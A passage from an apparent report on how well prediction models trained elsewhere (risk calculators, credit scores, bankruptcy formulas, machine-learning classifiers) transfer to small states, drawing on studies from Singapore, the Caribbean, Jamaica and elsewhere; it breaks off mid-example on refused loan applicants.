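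The advantage of theory depended on such unfamiliar lotteries. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, subjects had faced nearly the same lotteries. In an analysis of these groups alone, the four methods had nearly identical ranges of transfer error. People in different countries still valued the same lottery differently, but this increased the error of every method about equally. This suggests that a black box is riskiest when the new country has kinds of cases that were missing from the training data, such as households that live on remittances.

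Andrews and colleagues also worked out how well past transfers can forecast the next one. Their forecast is the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the transfer errors among *n* places, with one place used for training each time. The chance that the error in a further place falls inside this range is at least

2 × 0.95 × (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) − 1

The guarantee is 81% with 44 groups. It would be 68% with the 16 countries of the anaemia study and 27% with five countries. Adding countries would raise it, but surveying more people in each country would not. The formula assumes that the new place comes from the same pool as the others, which is doubtful for a tourist island if all the tested countries are large.

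### Two cases where foreign data did little harm

Mullick, Nourin and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia*, report an average loss of only 0.006 AUC when they held out each of five countries in turn. The average conceals a large loss in one country and small gains in the others:

| Held-out country | Women surveyed | Local AUC | Imported AUC | Change |
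|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 724,115 | 0.9196 | 0.8374 | −0.0822 |
| Afghanistan | 29,461 | 0.8713 | 0.8719 | +0.0006 |
| Pakistan | 15,068 | 0.6102 | 0.6219 | +0.0117 |
| Nepal | 14,845 | 0.6331 | 0.6484 | +0.0153 |
| Myanmar | 12,885 | 0.6427 | 0.6668 | +0.0241 |

The outcome is also unusual because the models predicted whether the survey would select a woman for its questions on domestic violence, not whether she had experienced any. The survey generally selects one woman per household, so the only eligible woman in a home is twice as likely to be chosen as a woman who lives with one other eligible woman. Organisers follow this rule in all five countries, so a model that has learned it in Nepal can use it in Pakistan.

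The models also used social facts such as age, education and marriage. In India, these raised a local model's AUC by 0.07 but did not help the imported models. In all five countries, the imported model scored slightly below a simple local model that used only household make-up and the selection rule. The study is therefore good evidence that a shared administrative rule transfers, but weak evidence that patterns in people's lives do.

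Results from Cyprus are more encouraging for small states. In *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026) forecast the island's COVID-19 cases a week ahead, using models trained either on Cypriot data alone or on data from Cyprus and other European countries. When the models used the previous two weeks of cases, adding foreign data cut the average percentage error from 27.4% to 24.5% for XGBoost, and from 32.4% to 24.1% for a transformer, a type of neural network. With only one week of past cases, foreign data slightly raised XGBoost's average percentage error, from 27.5% to 28.3%.

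The model was trained on data from Cyprus as well as other countries, so the experiment tests whether to add foreign data to local data, not whether to rely on foreign data alone. The result still matters because larger countries can easily outweigh a small one in pooled data. Pooling probably helped here because each forecast starts from Cyprus's own recent cases. The model learns from the foreign data how waves tend to rise and fall, and uses the latest local figures to estimate where the current wave stands. A credit model that assesses each applicant only once can't keep correcting its predictions this way.

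### What separates good transfers from bad ones

The clearest difference between models that transfer well and those that don't is whether the same process produces the outcome in both countries. A survey's selection rule is identical across borders, and epidemics spread in broadly similar ways. The link between ambition and school results depends more on culture and circumstances. Li and colleagues found that the importance of students' attitudes varied more with national development than the importance of their schools or families did. Someone deploying a model might therefore be more suspicious of it if it relies on attitudes and habits than if it relies on physical measurements.

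Models that use physical measurements can also fail if local values lie outside the training data. In Bolivia, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.677 when trained locally and 0.495 when trained abroad, no better than guessing. Tree-based models trained abroad still scored about 0.65. Altitude may explain the difference. Bolivian children live at altitudes from the lowlands to the high Andes, and a fixed weight learned in flatter countries may produce absurd predictions at the top of that range. A decision tree treats all altitudes above its highest cutoff alike, which limits the error. Logistic regression is simple, like the economic theories, but its linear form is used for convenience and isn't based on a theory of how altitude affects blood.

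How an imported model compares also depends on the quality of the local one. In Liberia, logistic regression did better with foreign data (0.594) than with local data (0.529), mainly because the local model was poor. In Pakistan, the imported model beat the full local one but still reached only 0.62. A small loss, or even a gain, therefore doesn't prove that an imported model is good enough to use.

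### Differences between these tests and real use

The school, anaemia and South Asian studies all use international surveys with the same questions in every country. This avoids many of the differences in how hospitals or banks record the same thing, so the studies probably understate how much performance a deployer would lose with its own records. But the researchers did not adjust the imported models locally, and a deployer could recover some of the loss by resetting the threshold or the overall level of the predictions.

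The anaemia study reports only AUC for its transfer tests and checks calibration only for local models. A ministry therefore can't use it to find out whether a model trained in another country would predict twice as many anaemic children as there are, an error that could ruin a plan for buying iron supplements.

No student lost a place and no child missed treatment because of these predictions, so the studies don't show how much harm a wrong score does. The anaemia models also estimate a condition that a blood test confirmed at about the same time, whereas a heart-risk calculator predicts illness years ahead, and researchers can check it only by following patients until some fall ill.

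## What patient studies in small states show about imported risk calculators

Medical risk calculators typically use facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking to predict illness over about ten years. The most convincing way to test them is to follow healthy people until some fall ill, and researchers in Singapore have done this for both diabetes and heart disease. Singapore has several million people, well above the usual cut-off for a small state, so they had more cases to work with than researchers in most small states would. In Trinidad, researchers compared people who already had heart disease with people who didn't, which is weaker evidence. A study in Barbados, Trinidad, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands compared five calculators with one another, but had no data yet on who fell ill.

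Few other studies exist. The review *Cardiovascular Disease Prognostic Models in Latin America and the Caribbean* found eight suitable studies in the whole region, and only one came from the Caribbean.

### Diabetes in Singapore

Chin, Chia and colleagues (2012), in *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes*, used a 1992 national health survey. They excluded people who already had diabetes and tried to trace the remaining 3,196 between 2004 and 2007. Of these, 1,401 had a follow-up blood test and complete records. About 109 of those 1,401, or 7.8%, had developed type 2 diabetes.

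The researchers then calculated what three American models would have predicted from the 1992 data. Each model is named after the study that supplied its data: ARIC (Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities), San Antonio, and Framingham, a long-running study of people in a Massachusetts town. For comparison, the researchers refitted each model's weights to the Singapore data.

| Model | AUC with American weights | AUC with local weights | Predicted incidence | Predicted incidence after recalibration |
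|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIC | 0.847 | 0.864 | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| San Antonio | 0.839 | 0.857 | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Framingham | 0.805 | 0.826 | 2.0% | 16.9% |

Using American weights instead of local ones lowered the AUC by only about 0.02, so the models still ranked Singaporeans by risk almost as well. They were much worse at predicting the number of diabetes cases. ARIC predicted 137 and San Antonio 189, while Framingham predicted 28, a quarter of the cases that occurred, so a ministry that used it to plan diabetes clinics would have prepared for too few patients.

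Two of the imported calculators, ARIC and San Antonio, still ranked people significantly better than either of the two blood-sugar tests a doctor might otherwise use, which had AUCs of about 0.78. Framingham's small advantage over those tests could have been due to chance.

### Why recalibration can fail

To recalibrate the models, Chin and colleagues used this formula:

risk = 1 − S^exp(*d*)

*S* is the chance that a local person with average risk factors stays free of diabetes, and *d* is the patient's score on the imported model minus that average person's score. If *S* is 95%, the average person's risk is 5%, and a patient who scores one point higher has a risk of 1 − 0.95^2.72, or 13%. The average risk comes from Singapore, but the American model still determines how far each patient is from the average.

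Recalibration works if the risk factors are about as strong in both places. In the San Antonio model, a woman's odds of diabetes are nearly twice those of an otherwise similar man. In Singapore, the researchers found no clear difference between the sexes. After recalibration, the model fitted men acceptably but still fitted women badly, because the formula had kept the American difference between the sexes.

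The Framingham model gave too much weight to HDL, the protective kind of cholesterol, and too little to being overweight. Its weight for HDL multiplies the odds by about 2.6, compared with 1.4 in the fuller Singapore analysis. Its weight for being overweight multiplies them by 1.35, compared with 2.1. The model counts people as overweight from a body mass index of 25, whereas the recommended cut-off for Singapore is 23.

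The formula also corrects only the risk of the average person, so the average predicted risk across the population can still be wrong. Suppose a fifth of people have a risk factor that raises their risk from 5% to 10%, so that 6% of the population falls ill. If the imported model treats the factor as multiplying risk by eight, the formula gives these people a risk of about 27% and everyone else about 4%. The average prediction is then 8.4%, even though the prediction for the average person is exactly right. Such errors could help explain how the Framingham prediction went from a quarter of the true figure to more than double it.

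Chin and colleagues recalibrated the Framingham model separately for Chinese and non-Chinese participants to test whether Singapore's ethnic mix explained the model's poor fit. It still fitted both groups poorly, so they concluded that differences in the strength of risk factors probably contributed.

Some of these differences may come from who took part. Of the people tested, 35.5% had a family history of diabetes, compared with about a quarter of those who were only interviewed or didn't return. When the researchers used statistical estimates to fill in missing data for 942 interviewees, the effects of blood sugar and body fat no longer differed significantly from those in America. A small state could easily mistake uneven participation like this for a local disease pattern.

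For Asian populations without their own long-term data, the paper recommends the ARIC model, recalibrated on a pilot group of several hundred people. A small state could realistically recruit that many, but the estimate of its local rate would be rough. At Singapore's rate, 300 people would produce about 23 cases in 13 years, and the 95% range for the true rate would be about 5% to 11%. The paper also tested its recalibrated models on the same people who had supplied the local averages, which makes the results look better than they would on other people.

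### Heart disease in Singapore

A newer study avoids that last problem. Lim, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, recalibrated a model on one group of Singaporeans and tested it on another. They used national registries to identify heart attacks, strokes and deaths, so they didn't have to rely on people coming back. Average follow-up was more than ten years in both groups.

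The model was the version for white patients of the Pooled Cohort Equations, an American calculator of heart attack and stroke risk. With its original settings, it overestimated risk in Chinese and Malay participants. The researchers recalibrated it separately for each sex and ethnic group and applied it to 8,385 new people. It predicted 906 events, and 880 occurred.

That close match in the total hid larger errors within the groups. The model predicted 75 events among Chinese women, who had 50, and 112 among Malay women, who had 151. The Malay women were older and more often had diabetes or high blood pressure, which may explain part of the error.

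Lim and colleagues also tested SCORE2 Asia-Pacific, a European model that its developers had adjusted with national death rates and a multiplier for low-risk countries in the region. Among the 60% of Chinese participants with the lowest scores, it predicted more than twice the observed risk. Predictions from the two models recalibrated on Singaporean data, one of which is in the country's current guideline, came closer to the observed risk.

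Even so, using SCORE2 was better than using no model. The researchers calculated each model's net benefit, which weighs the people a doctor would rightly treat against those the doctor would treat needlessly. At treatment thresholds from 5% to 20%, all three models had a higher net benefit than treating everybody or treating nobody.

### Patients and healthy volunteers in Trinidad

*Evaluating Cardiovascular Disease (CVD) risk scores* (Hosein, Stoute and colleagues, 2020) compared 252 patients with cardiovascular disease (disease of the heart or blood vessels) from four hospitals in Trinidad with 526 volunteers without it, recruited with flyers. For the patients, the researchers took measurements from hospital records of the first diagnosis and asked about habits at that time. They then calculated the ten-year risk that three foreign calculators would have shown: ASSIGN from Scotland, QRISK2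 from England and Wales, and Framingham from the United States.

| Calculator | AUC | Patients above 20% risk | Patients below 10% risk | Volunteers above 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSIGN | 0.93 | 33% | 43% | 4% |
| Framingham | 0.92 | 50% | 22% | 5% |
| QRISK2 | 0.96 | 48% | 21% | 3% |

These AUCs are very high, yet at least half of the patients did not score as high risk. Both results can be true because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A patient at 12% and a volunteer at 3% are ranked correctly, although both are below the 20% threshold for high risk.

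A calculator can miss many future patients even when its risk estimates are correct, so missed patients don't prove Hosein and colleagues' conclusion that the calculators underestimated risk in people with the disease. Suppose 900 people each have a true risk of 5% and another 100 each have a true risk of 25%. The first group will have 45 events and the second 25. A calculator that gives everyone the right risk will therefore rate only 25 of the 70 future patients, or 36%, as high risk. Most events happen to people at modest risk because there are far more of them than people at high risk.

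A model built from regional data has the same limitation. In *Derivation, internal validation, and recalibration of a cardiovascular risk score*, Carrillo-Larco, Stern and colleagues (2022) used nine long-term studies from Latin America and the Caribbean to build Globorisk-LAC. Its calibration was good for men and fair for women, but a 20% risk threshold identified only 22% of the people who went on to have an event. Lowering the threshold to 10% raised this to 52%, but also increased the share of people flagged who stayed well from 6% to 21%.

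The Trinidad AUCs also make the calculators look better than they are. The volunteers had a mean age of 35 and the patients 56, and every heart-risk calculator gives older people higher scores. If ages in each group followed a bell curve with the spreads the paper reports, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.88. A doctor needs to distinguish the risks of two people who are both 56, and comparing patients with much younger volunteers is a weak test of how well the calculators do that.

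Scoring patients at diagnosis creates further problems. A ten-year calculator should identify them years before diagnosis, when they were younger and would have scored lower. A heart attack can itself change blood pressure and cholesterol readings, and the study leaves out people who died before they could take part. The reported numbers also contain an error. The paper gives Framingham scores for 727 people but lists 485 volunteers and 142 patients, a total of 627.

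The study does show that a Trinidadian doctor who treats only patients scoring above 20% would leave out many who later fall ill. To find out whether the calculators underestimate risk, researchers would have to check whether, for example, more than 10% of people who score 10% have an event.

### Five calculators, one group of patients

Schwartz, Howitt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing cardiovascular disease risk and social determinants of health*, applied five calculators to the same 1,777 adults in the Eastern Caribbean, who were aged 40 to 74 and had no known cardiovascular disease. Two were versions of the Framingham model, two were World Health Organization (WHO) charts, and the fifth was the Pooled Cohort Equations. The Framingham and WHO pairs each had one version that needs a blood test and one that uses body mass index instead.

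| Calculator | Outcomes counted | Mean risk | Mean risk, age 40–49 | Mean risk, age 70–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham, no blood test | Broad | 17.5% | 7.3% | 36.0% |
| Framingham, blood test | Broad | 14.0% | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | Heart attack and stroke | 9.4% | 2.9% | 25.7% |
| WHO, blood test | Heart attack and stroke | 7.1% | 2.8% | 17.1% |
| WHO, no blood test | Heart attack and stroke | 6.7% | 2.9% | 15.9% |

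The Framingham version without a blood test put 31% of people above 20% risk. The corresponding WHO chart put 2% there.

WHO's *HEARTS technical package for cardiovascular disease management in primary health care* (2020) advises a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and a check-up every three months for people whose risk is above 20%. Under this rule, a clinic with 1,000 similar patients would prescribe statins to 310 people and hold 1,240 check-ups a year if it used the Framingham scores, compared with 20 people and 80 check-ups if it used the WHO chart.

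The treatment of at least 290 patients would therefore depend on which calculator the clinic uses. If Framingham's estimates are correct, at least 58 of these patients will have a cardiovascular event within ten years, and treatment that cuts risk by a quarter would prevent about 14 of those events. If the estimates are too high, many of the 290 will take a daily drug and travel to appointments for little benefit, and the clinic will have less time for other patients.

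In practice, the difference would be smaller. WHO intends the chart without a blood test mainly for deciding whom to refer. It recommends a blood test for anyone at 10% or above, which would be about 230 people in this clinic. Patients with very high blood pressure should receive drugs whatever their score. But the simpler chart leaves out diabetes, which more than a fifth of the Eastern Caribbean group had. Among people with diabetes whom the blood-test chart places above 20%, the simpler chart places only about 45% of men and 25% of women above that level.

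The calculators disagree partly because they count different outcomes. Framingham includes chest pain from heart disease, heart failure, brief strokes that leave no lasting damage, and blocked arteries in the legs, so its figures should be higher. The Pooled Cohort Equations and the WHO charts all predict heart attacks and strokes, so different outcomes cannot explain the gap between them. Their averages are almost the same for people in their forties, but for people over 70 the Pooled Cohort Equations give 25.7% and the WHO blood-test chart gives 17.1%.

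Part of it may come from having to fit Caribbean patients into American racial categories. The Pooled Cohort Equations accept only "African American" or "Other" as a patient's race. Schwartz and colleagues counted everyone who ticked "Black or African" or "Caribbean" as African American, although the data for that category came from Americans with different lives and health care.

Nobody can say which calculator is right without following patients over time. Schwartz and colleagues mention evidence that Framingham may underestimate risk in the Caribbean, but they cite the Trinidad study, which couldn't test this.

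### Disagreement as a warning sign

A hospital can detect errors by comparing two calculators before anyone falls ill. If both predict the same outcome over the same period for the same patients and their average predictions differ by half, at least one of them is wrong. This check needs only patient records and an afternoon's work, so it suits places where cases are scarce. It also shows which patients' treatment depends on the choice of calculator, so doctors can review those patients first.

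Agreement between calculators is weaker evidence of accuracy when they share origins. The two WHO charts give similar averages, but the same researchers built both from the same data, so they could easily share an error. The Pooled Cohort Equations also drew partly on Framingham data. A deployer should compare calculators with different origins where it can.

Calculators disagree in large countries too. In Brazil, *Concordância entre Framingham, Pooled Cohort Equations e Globorisk-LAC* compared three of them on 4,416 people. The median predicted risk was 9.2% with Framingham, 3.6% with the Pooled Cohort Equations and 4.7% with Globorisk-LAC. Disagreement therefore does not prove that a population is unusual. But Brazil has many more heart attacks than Barbados, so it will take far less time to find out which calculator is most accurate there.

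### How WHO made a chart for the Caribbean

The WHO charts try to solve the problem of scarce local data by combining risk patterns from rich countries with disease rates from each region. Kaptoge, Pennells and colleagues (2019), in *World Health Organization cardiovascular disease risk charts*, describe the method:

1. They pooled 85 long-term studies with 376,177 people and 19,333 heart attacks and strokes in the first ten years. Two thirds of the people lived in Europe and 23% in North America, and most of the rest were in Japan or Australia.
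2. From these data they estimated how much each risk factor multiplies a person's risk, with separate models for men and women and for heart attacks and strokes. At age 60, for example, smoking multiplies a man's rate of heart attacks by 1.76 and a woman's by 2.87.
3. For each of 21 world regions, they took estimates of average blood pressure, cholesterol and other factors by age and sex, along with estimated rates of heart attack and stroke.
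4. They reset each model's level to match the region's rates, while keeping the multipliers from the pooled studies.
5. They combined the heart-attack and stroke risks into one figure and printed it in a chart.

A 60-year-old male smoker without diabetes, with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and cholesterol of 5, has a ten-year risk of 11% in Andean Latin America but 30% in central Asia.

Some evidence supports keeping the multipliers. When Kaptoge and colleagues re-estimated them from Asia-Pacific studies, they got similar values and almost identical discrimination. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues found that risk factors in Latin America and the Caribbean were broadly as strong as in an earlier global model.

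The evidence for the regional levels is weaker. For most regions, the researchers checked the charts' predictions against the same estimates of disease rates they had used to set the level. This check can reveal errors in the calculation but not in the estimates. They compared predicted risks with recorded events in only one outside group, from New Zealand, and found good agreement over five years.

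Schwartz and colleagues contradict themselves about the Caribbean data behind the charts. In their introduction, they write that WHO validated the Caribbean chart with data from Trinidad and Barbados. In their discussion, they write that the validation included no Caribbean studies, and that the models were recalibrated partly with surveys from five Caribbean countries.

According to the WHO paper, the 19 outside studies used to test the models included people from China, Thailand, Iran, New Zealand and Britain, among other places, but none from the Caribbean. The researchers recalibrated the models using modelled regional estimates. They used the national surveys only afterwards, to illustrate how many people in each country would score as high risk. Such surveys may have fed into the estimates of average blood pressure or cholesterol, but they don't record who later has a heart attack.

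It is less clear whether any Caribbean people contributed to the multipliers. Schwartz and colleagues report one study from Puerto Rico, while Carrillo-Larco and colleagues say that none of the studies came from Latin America or the Caribbean. The WHO paper's regional totals are consistent with either account. Even if the Puerto Rican study was included, the Caribbean chart is based on almost no direct evidence about who falls ill on the smaller islands.

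### What one regional chart hides

Seventeen countries and territories share the Caribbean chart, including Bermuda, Cuba, Haiti, Guyana and Saint Lucia. Roughly three quarters of their people live in Cuba, Haiti and the Dominican Republic, so the smaller islands barely affect a regional disease rate. Even if the rate in Antigua were half or double the average, a doctor there would get the same risk from the chart as a doctor in Havana would for the same patient.

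Globorisk-LAC's separate charts for 31 countries differ widely. For a 60-year-old woman who smokes and has diabetes, a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a cholesterol level of 5, the ten-year risk is 10% in Chile and 42% in Guyana. The median across the countries is 23%. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues attribute most of the gap to death rates, since cardiovascular disease kills people in Guyana at 3.5 times the rate in Chile.

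But a national chart can also be wrong. The researchers estimated the number of heart attacks and strokes in each country by dividing its deaths from them by the share of cases that are fatal in the region. If a country has 30 deaths and the regional share is 30%, the method gives 100 cases. If half of the country's patients die because they reach hospital late, the true number is 60. The chart would then overstate the risk of having a heart attack in countries where patients are less likely to survive one.

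Carrillo-Larco and colleagues also compared the WHO charts with outcomes for 21,378 people in the region, 1,202 of whom had an event. The blood-test charts underestimated risk by 18% in men and 40% in women. Correcting the Eastern Caribbean results by those amounts would raise the mean risk from 7.1% to about 10.5%, close to the 9.4% from the Pooled Cohort Equations. This correction is rough because the comparison pools the whole region and its participants may differ from people in Barbados or Saint Lucia. Still, it suggests that a Caribbean doctor should not trust the lowest estimate just because it comes from the only chart labelled for the region.

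### The new American equations

The American Heart Association has since released PREVENT, a set of equations that leaves out race and uses recent data from more than six million people. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared it with the Pooled Cohort Equations in 298,276 American patients. The older equations substantially overestimated risk in every ethnic group, while PREVENT's estimates were close to the observed risk in most of them. When a small state uses an older imported calculator, some of the error may therefore be due to the calculator's age.

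A Caribbean hospital could use the basic PREVENT equations, which need ordinary facts such as age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function and current medicines. Schwartz and colleagues write that PREVENT can't be used outside the United States because it requires an American postal code, but *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* says that only an optional measure of neighbourhood deprivation in the expanded version requires one.

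The closest evidence for Pacific states comes from *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, which tested the equations on 542,848 American adults. Calibration, where 1 is perfect, was 0.86 for 7,716 Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders and 1.18 for Asian Americans. These errors run in opposite directions, so combining the two groups, as some statistics do, would hide both. Everyone in the study lived in the United States, with its food and hospitals, so the results may not hold in Samoa or Tonga. Lim and colleagues did not test PREVENT in Singapore.

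The Eastern Caribbean study could supply some of the missing evidence. It recruited people between 2013 and 2018, and Schwartz and colleagues plan to compare the calculators' predictions with later events. Over ten years, the WHO blood-test chart predicts about 126 heart attacks and strokes among the 1,777 people, and the Pooled Cohort Equations predict 167. Chance would rarely move the count by more than about 25, so the total could show which calculator is closer. On a single island with a quarter of the participants, the predictions would be about 32 and 42, and chance could account for the difference.

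## What lenders' records show about imported credit models

Lenders should be quick to find errors in an imported credit model. Credit scores often predict missed payments over the next 12 months, so a lender can check a score after about a year, while researchers may wait ten years to learn whether a heart-risk calculator was right. Defaults are also much more common than heart attacks. But lenders keep most of their records private, and those records leave out everyone they turned away.

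### The Jamaican credit score

A credit bureau collects repayment records from lenders and sells them reports on people who apply for loans. Creditinfo, a group with bureaus in about ten countries, opened Jamaica's first licensed bureau in 2013. Before the launch, a company representative told the Jamaica Observer (2012) that a bureau in a small market has to adjust to the specifics of its territory. But when Creditinfo began selling credit scores there in October 2013, it used what it called an "expert model". It later said the model drew on features of another market "with vast similarities to Jamaica", but did not name that market.

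In May 2016 the bureau switched to a score built on Jamaican records. Jackson (2016), in *Creditinfo localises credit scoring, cites high credit card usage*, reports that the old and new models use largely the same facts about a borrower but weight them differently. Paul Randall, a Creditinfo executive, said the weight on credit cards changed because Jamaicans hold many cards for the country's level of development, though he did not say in which direction. He also highlighted a change concerning new loans. Creditinfo often sees risk jump when a borrower takes one out, but loans in Jamaica remained relatively safe. Randall tentatively suggested that the Jamaican market is conservative, while some bigger markets have much more high-risk lending.

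If that is right, a new loan means different things in the two markets. Where risky lending is common, it may mean that someone short of money has found a lender willing to take a chance. In a conservative market, it means that a cautious bank has just vetted and approved the borrower. A model from the first kind of market would then give borrowers lower scores for having passed a strict check, and raising or lowering all its scores together would not fix this.

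The new score estimates the chance that a borrower will be more than 90 days late and more than $1,000 behind within 12 months. If the $1,000 is in Jamaican dollars, as the other figures in Jackson's article appear to be, it was worth about US$8 at the time, so nearly any loan three months late would meet the $1,000 threshold.

Creditinfo said that the local score predicts default better, which is plausible, but it published no error rates with the claim. By May 2016 it had been selling the old scores for more than two and a half years, so it could have compared the two models on the same borrowers. The case is fairly good evidence of which patterns differed, but without that comparison, outsiders can't tell how often the imported score misjudged borrowers or how many people lost a loan because of it.

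The company says that building a local score typically takes nine to 18 consecutive months of data. Even a much smaller country might be able to build one if its lenders pooled their records. Suppose a country of 100,000 people has 20,000 borrowers, of whom 5% default each year. A bureau covering every loan would record 1,000 defaults a year, enough to re-estimate a model with a few dozen weights, while a bank with a twentieth of the market would record only 50.

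A study by Jamaica's competition authority, the Fair Trading Commission, found that many lenders send data to only one or two of the country's three licensed credit bureaus (Jamaica Observer, 2025). One bureau has issued no reports since 2022 and says this is because it lacks access to important lenders' data. Creditinfo Jamaica, now called EveryData, is one of the two still active. The bureaus' databases miss many people who borrow through hire purchase or informal savings groups called "partner" plans, and they contain too few microfinance loans.

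Borrowers in Jamaica made nearly 6,000 complaints about errors in credit reports in 2023, twice as many as five years earlier. The complaints concern wrong or outdated records rather than the scoring formula, but a formula fitted to Jamaican data is affected by the gaps and mistakes in those data. The Jamaica Gleaner (2024) also reports that most banks rely on the same bureau. If one bank refuses an applicant because of a wrong score, the next bank may therefore see the same score.

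### A bankruptcy formula tested in 34 countries

Lending to companies offers a better documented test. In 1968 Edward Altman, an American finance scholar, compared 33 bankrupt manufacturers with 33 healthy ones and combined several accounting ratios into a "Z-score". A later version covers firms in other industries and firms that are not on a stock exchange:

Z″ = 6.56 × (working capital ÷ total assets) + 3.26 × (retained earnings ÷ total assets) + 6.72 × (operating profit ÷ total assets) + 1.05 × (equity ÷ total liabilities)

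Working capital is short-term assets minus short-term debts, and retained earnings are past profits the firm has kept. A score above 2.6 puts a firm in the "safe" zone, and one below 1.1 puts it in the "distress" zone. A firm with ratios of 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.80 scores 2.48, just below the safe zone.

In *Financial Distress Prediction in an International Context* (2017), Altman, Iwanicz-Drozdowska and colleagues tested this version on firms in 31 European countries and three others. Its accuracy was about 0.75 in most countries. They write that estimating a separate model for each country, with additional variables, can raise accuracy above 0.90.

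Some of the improvement from 0.75 to 0.90 may come from the additional variables, which an international model could use as well, so the whole gap should not be attributed to importing a formula. The higher figure is also in some doubt. Dolinšek and Kovač (2024), in *Application of the Altman Model for the Prediction of Financial Distress*, summarise a 2014 version of the study, which they say covered 35 countries. In their account, the results above 90% came from a few countries where the general model already worked exceptionally well.

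There is little evidence for small countries. Slovenia has about two million people, just above the usual cut-off for a small state. Dolinšek and Kovač report that the 2014 version found an AUC of 0.72 there, using 41 firms. Even if those firms were split evenly between failures and survivors, the 95% range would be about 0.56 to 0.88. The sample is too small to show whether the formula is nearly useless in Slovenia or better than average.

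Dolinšek and Kovač then tested the formula themselves on 33 bankrupt Slovenian firms and 33 that were still trading. It classified 47 of the 66 correctly with the upper threshold of 2.6, and 53 with the lower threshold of 1.1. A Slovenian lender could therefore have classified six more of these firms correctly by changing the threshold, without refitting the formula. But half of the firms in the test were bankrupt, a far higher share than any bank would have among its customers, so the test doesn't show how many of a bank's bankruptcy warnings would be false.

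Thresholds also go out of date in the economies where they were developed. In his lecture slides *Evolution of bankruptcy prediction models*, Altman (2016) estimates that the distress threshold caught 93% of a group of firms that went bankrupt in 2011–2014, but also wrongly flagged about 35% of healthy companies that had issued riskier, high-yield bonds. He lists heavier corporate borrowing among the changes that have raised the number of false alarms over time.

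For emerging markets, the slides describe how an analyst can correct the American score by hand. The analyst first converts the score into the equivalent American bond rating, then lowers it by a full class, for example from BB to B, if the firm is highly vulnerable to a fall in its country's currency. The analyst then makes smaller adjustments for the industry's local risk, the firm's competitive position and any special guarantees. The currency adjustment alone is large, since about 11% by value of American bonds issued with a BB rating between 1971 and 2015 defaulted within five years, compared with 28% of those rated B. An analyst in a small state can make these corrections without any record of local defaults, but would need one to check whether a full class was the right amount.

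### Patterns that travel

The formula probably still works to some extent so far from its 66 American firms because of what it measures. In *Financial distress prediction in an international context*, Laitinen and Suvas (2016) examined whether cultural differences change the signs of approaching failure. The ratio of equity to assets and the return on assets were central to their models in every culture, and allowing for culture only slightly improved the predictions. A firm with small reserves that keeps losing money will run out of it in Ljubljana just as it would in Ohio. The same process produces the outcome in both places, as with the survey rule and the epidemics in the cross-country experiments.

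Psychometric credit scoring uses behavioural data about an applicant's character, and lenders use it for people with little or no borrowing history. In a study of 26,638 borrowers in five Latin American countries, the scores had a similar relation to default in every country. Default rates fell steadily from the worst score band to the best. At the best cutoff in each sample, the share of defaulters who scored below it was 20 to 42 percentage points higher than the share of repayers who did. The similarity between countries may seem surprising, since attitudes were among the signals that changed most between countries in the study of school achievement.

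The AUCs ranged from 0.629 to 0.767, so the scores put about 14 more of every 100 pairs of borrowers in the wrong order in the weakest sample than in the strongest. The study covered only one region, so it is weaker evidence about a model that moves from a large rich economy to a small island. Neither AUC nor the gap at the best cutoff shows whether borrowers with a predicted default rate of 10% actually defaulted at that rate in any of the five countries.

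### Steady ranking, wrong probabilities

The split between ranking and probabilities in Singapore's diabetes models also appears in credit. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports it for loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. The researchers trained three types of model on 134,804 loans made in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans made in 2016. The models ranked loans about as well in the later year. Logistic regression, for example, had an AUC of 0.637 on 2013 loans kept out of training and 0.653 on the 2016 loans.

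The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models' predicted risks differed from the observed ones by seven to eight percentage points on average. Shifting each model's predictions so that their average matched the 2016 default rate cut this error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Models trained on 2016 loans had AUCs only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than the original models, so there was little sign that the features' relationship to default had changed.

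Errors of this size matter because lenders use default probabilities to set interest rates. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $100, gets nothing back from defaulters and only wants to break even. If it expects 15.6% of borrowers to default, it must charge 18.5% interest. If 23.3% default, it loses about $9 per loan. If only 8% default, borrowers are paying more than twice the 8.7% rate that would have been enough. AUC would be equally good in all three cases, so a manager who watches only AUC would not see the error.

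Shoeibi and colleagues could not establish why the default rate rose. Borrowers may have become riskier, but the dataset also leaves out loans that had not yet ended in repayment or default. The data would therefore include a 2016 loan that defaulted early but might omit one whose borrower was still paying on time. A bank with a young loan book can also get a default rate that is too high if it counts only finished loans, and it would then adjust an imported model to match that rate.

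The study applied US models to US loans from a different period, so the size of the error doesn't indicate how large it would be on an island. But the study gives some idea of how hard subtler changes are to detect. The researchers altered some of the 2016 outcomes to create an artificial change in what two features predicted. Their test responded clearly for only one of the three types of model, and only at the strongest setting, which changed 9.2% of the outcomes. If that is the limit of detection with nearly 300,000 loans, a lender with 500 is very unlikely to notice such a change in its repayment figures.

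### What refused applicants would have shown

A lender learns how a loan turns out only if it makes the loan. Suppose an island bank uses an imported model to refuse anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. Suppose also that the model accurately predicts the risk for people with steady jobs, but overestimates it for seasonal hotel workers and underestimates it for shopkeepers who depend on cruise ships.

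| Applicants | Number | Predicted default | True default | Decision | Defaults the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady jobs | 700 | 5% | 5% | Lend | 35 |
| Hotel workers | 200 | 20% | 5% | Refuse | None |
| Shopkeepers | 100 | 5% | 20% | Lend | 20 |

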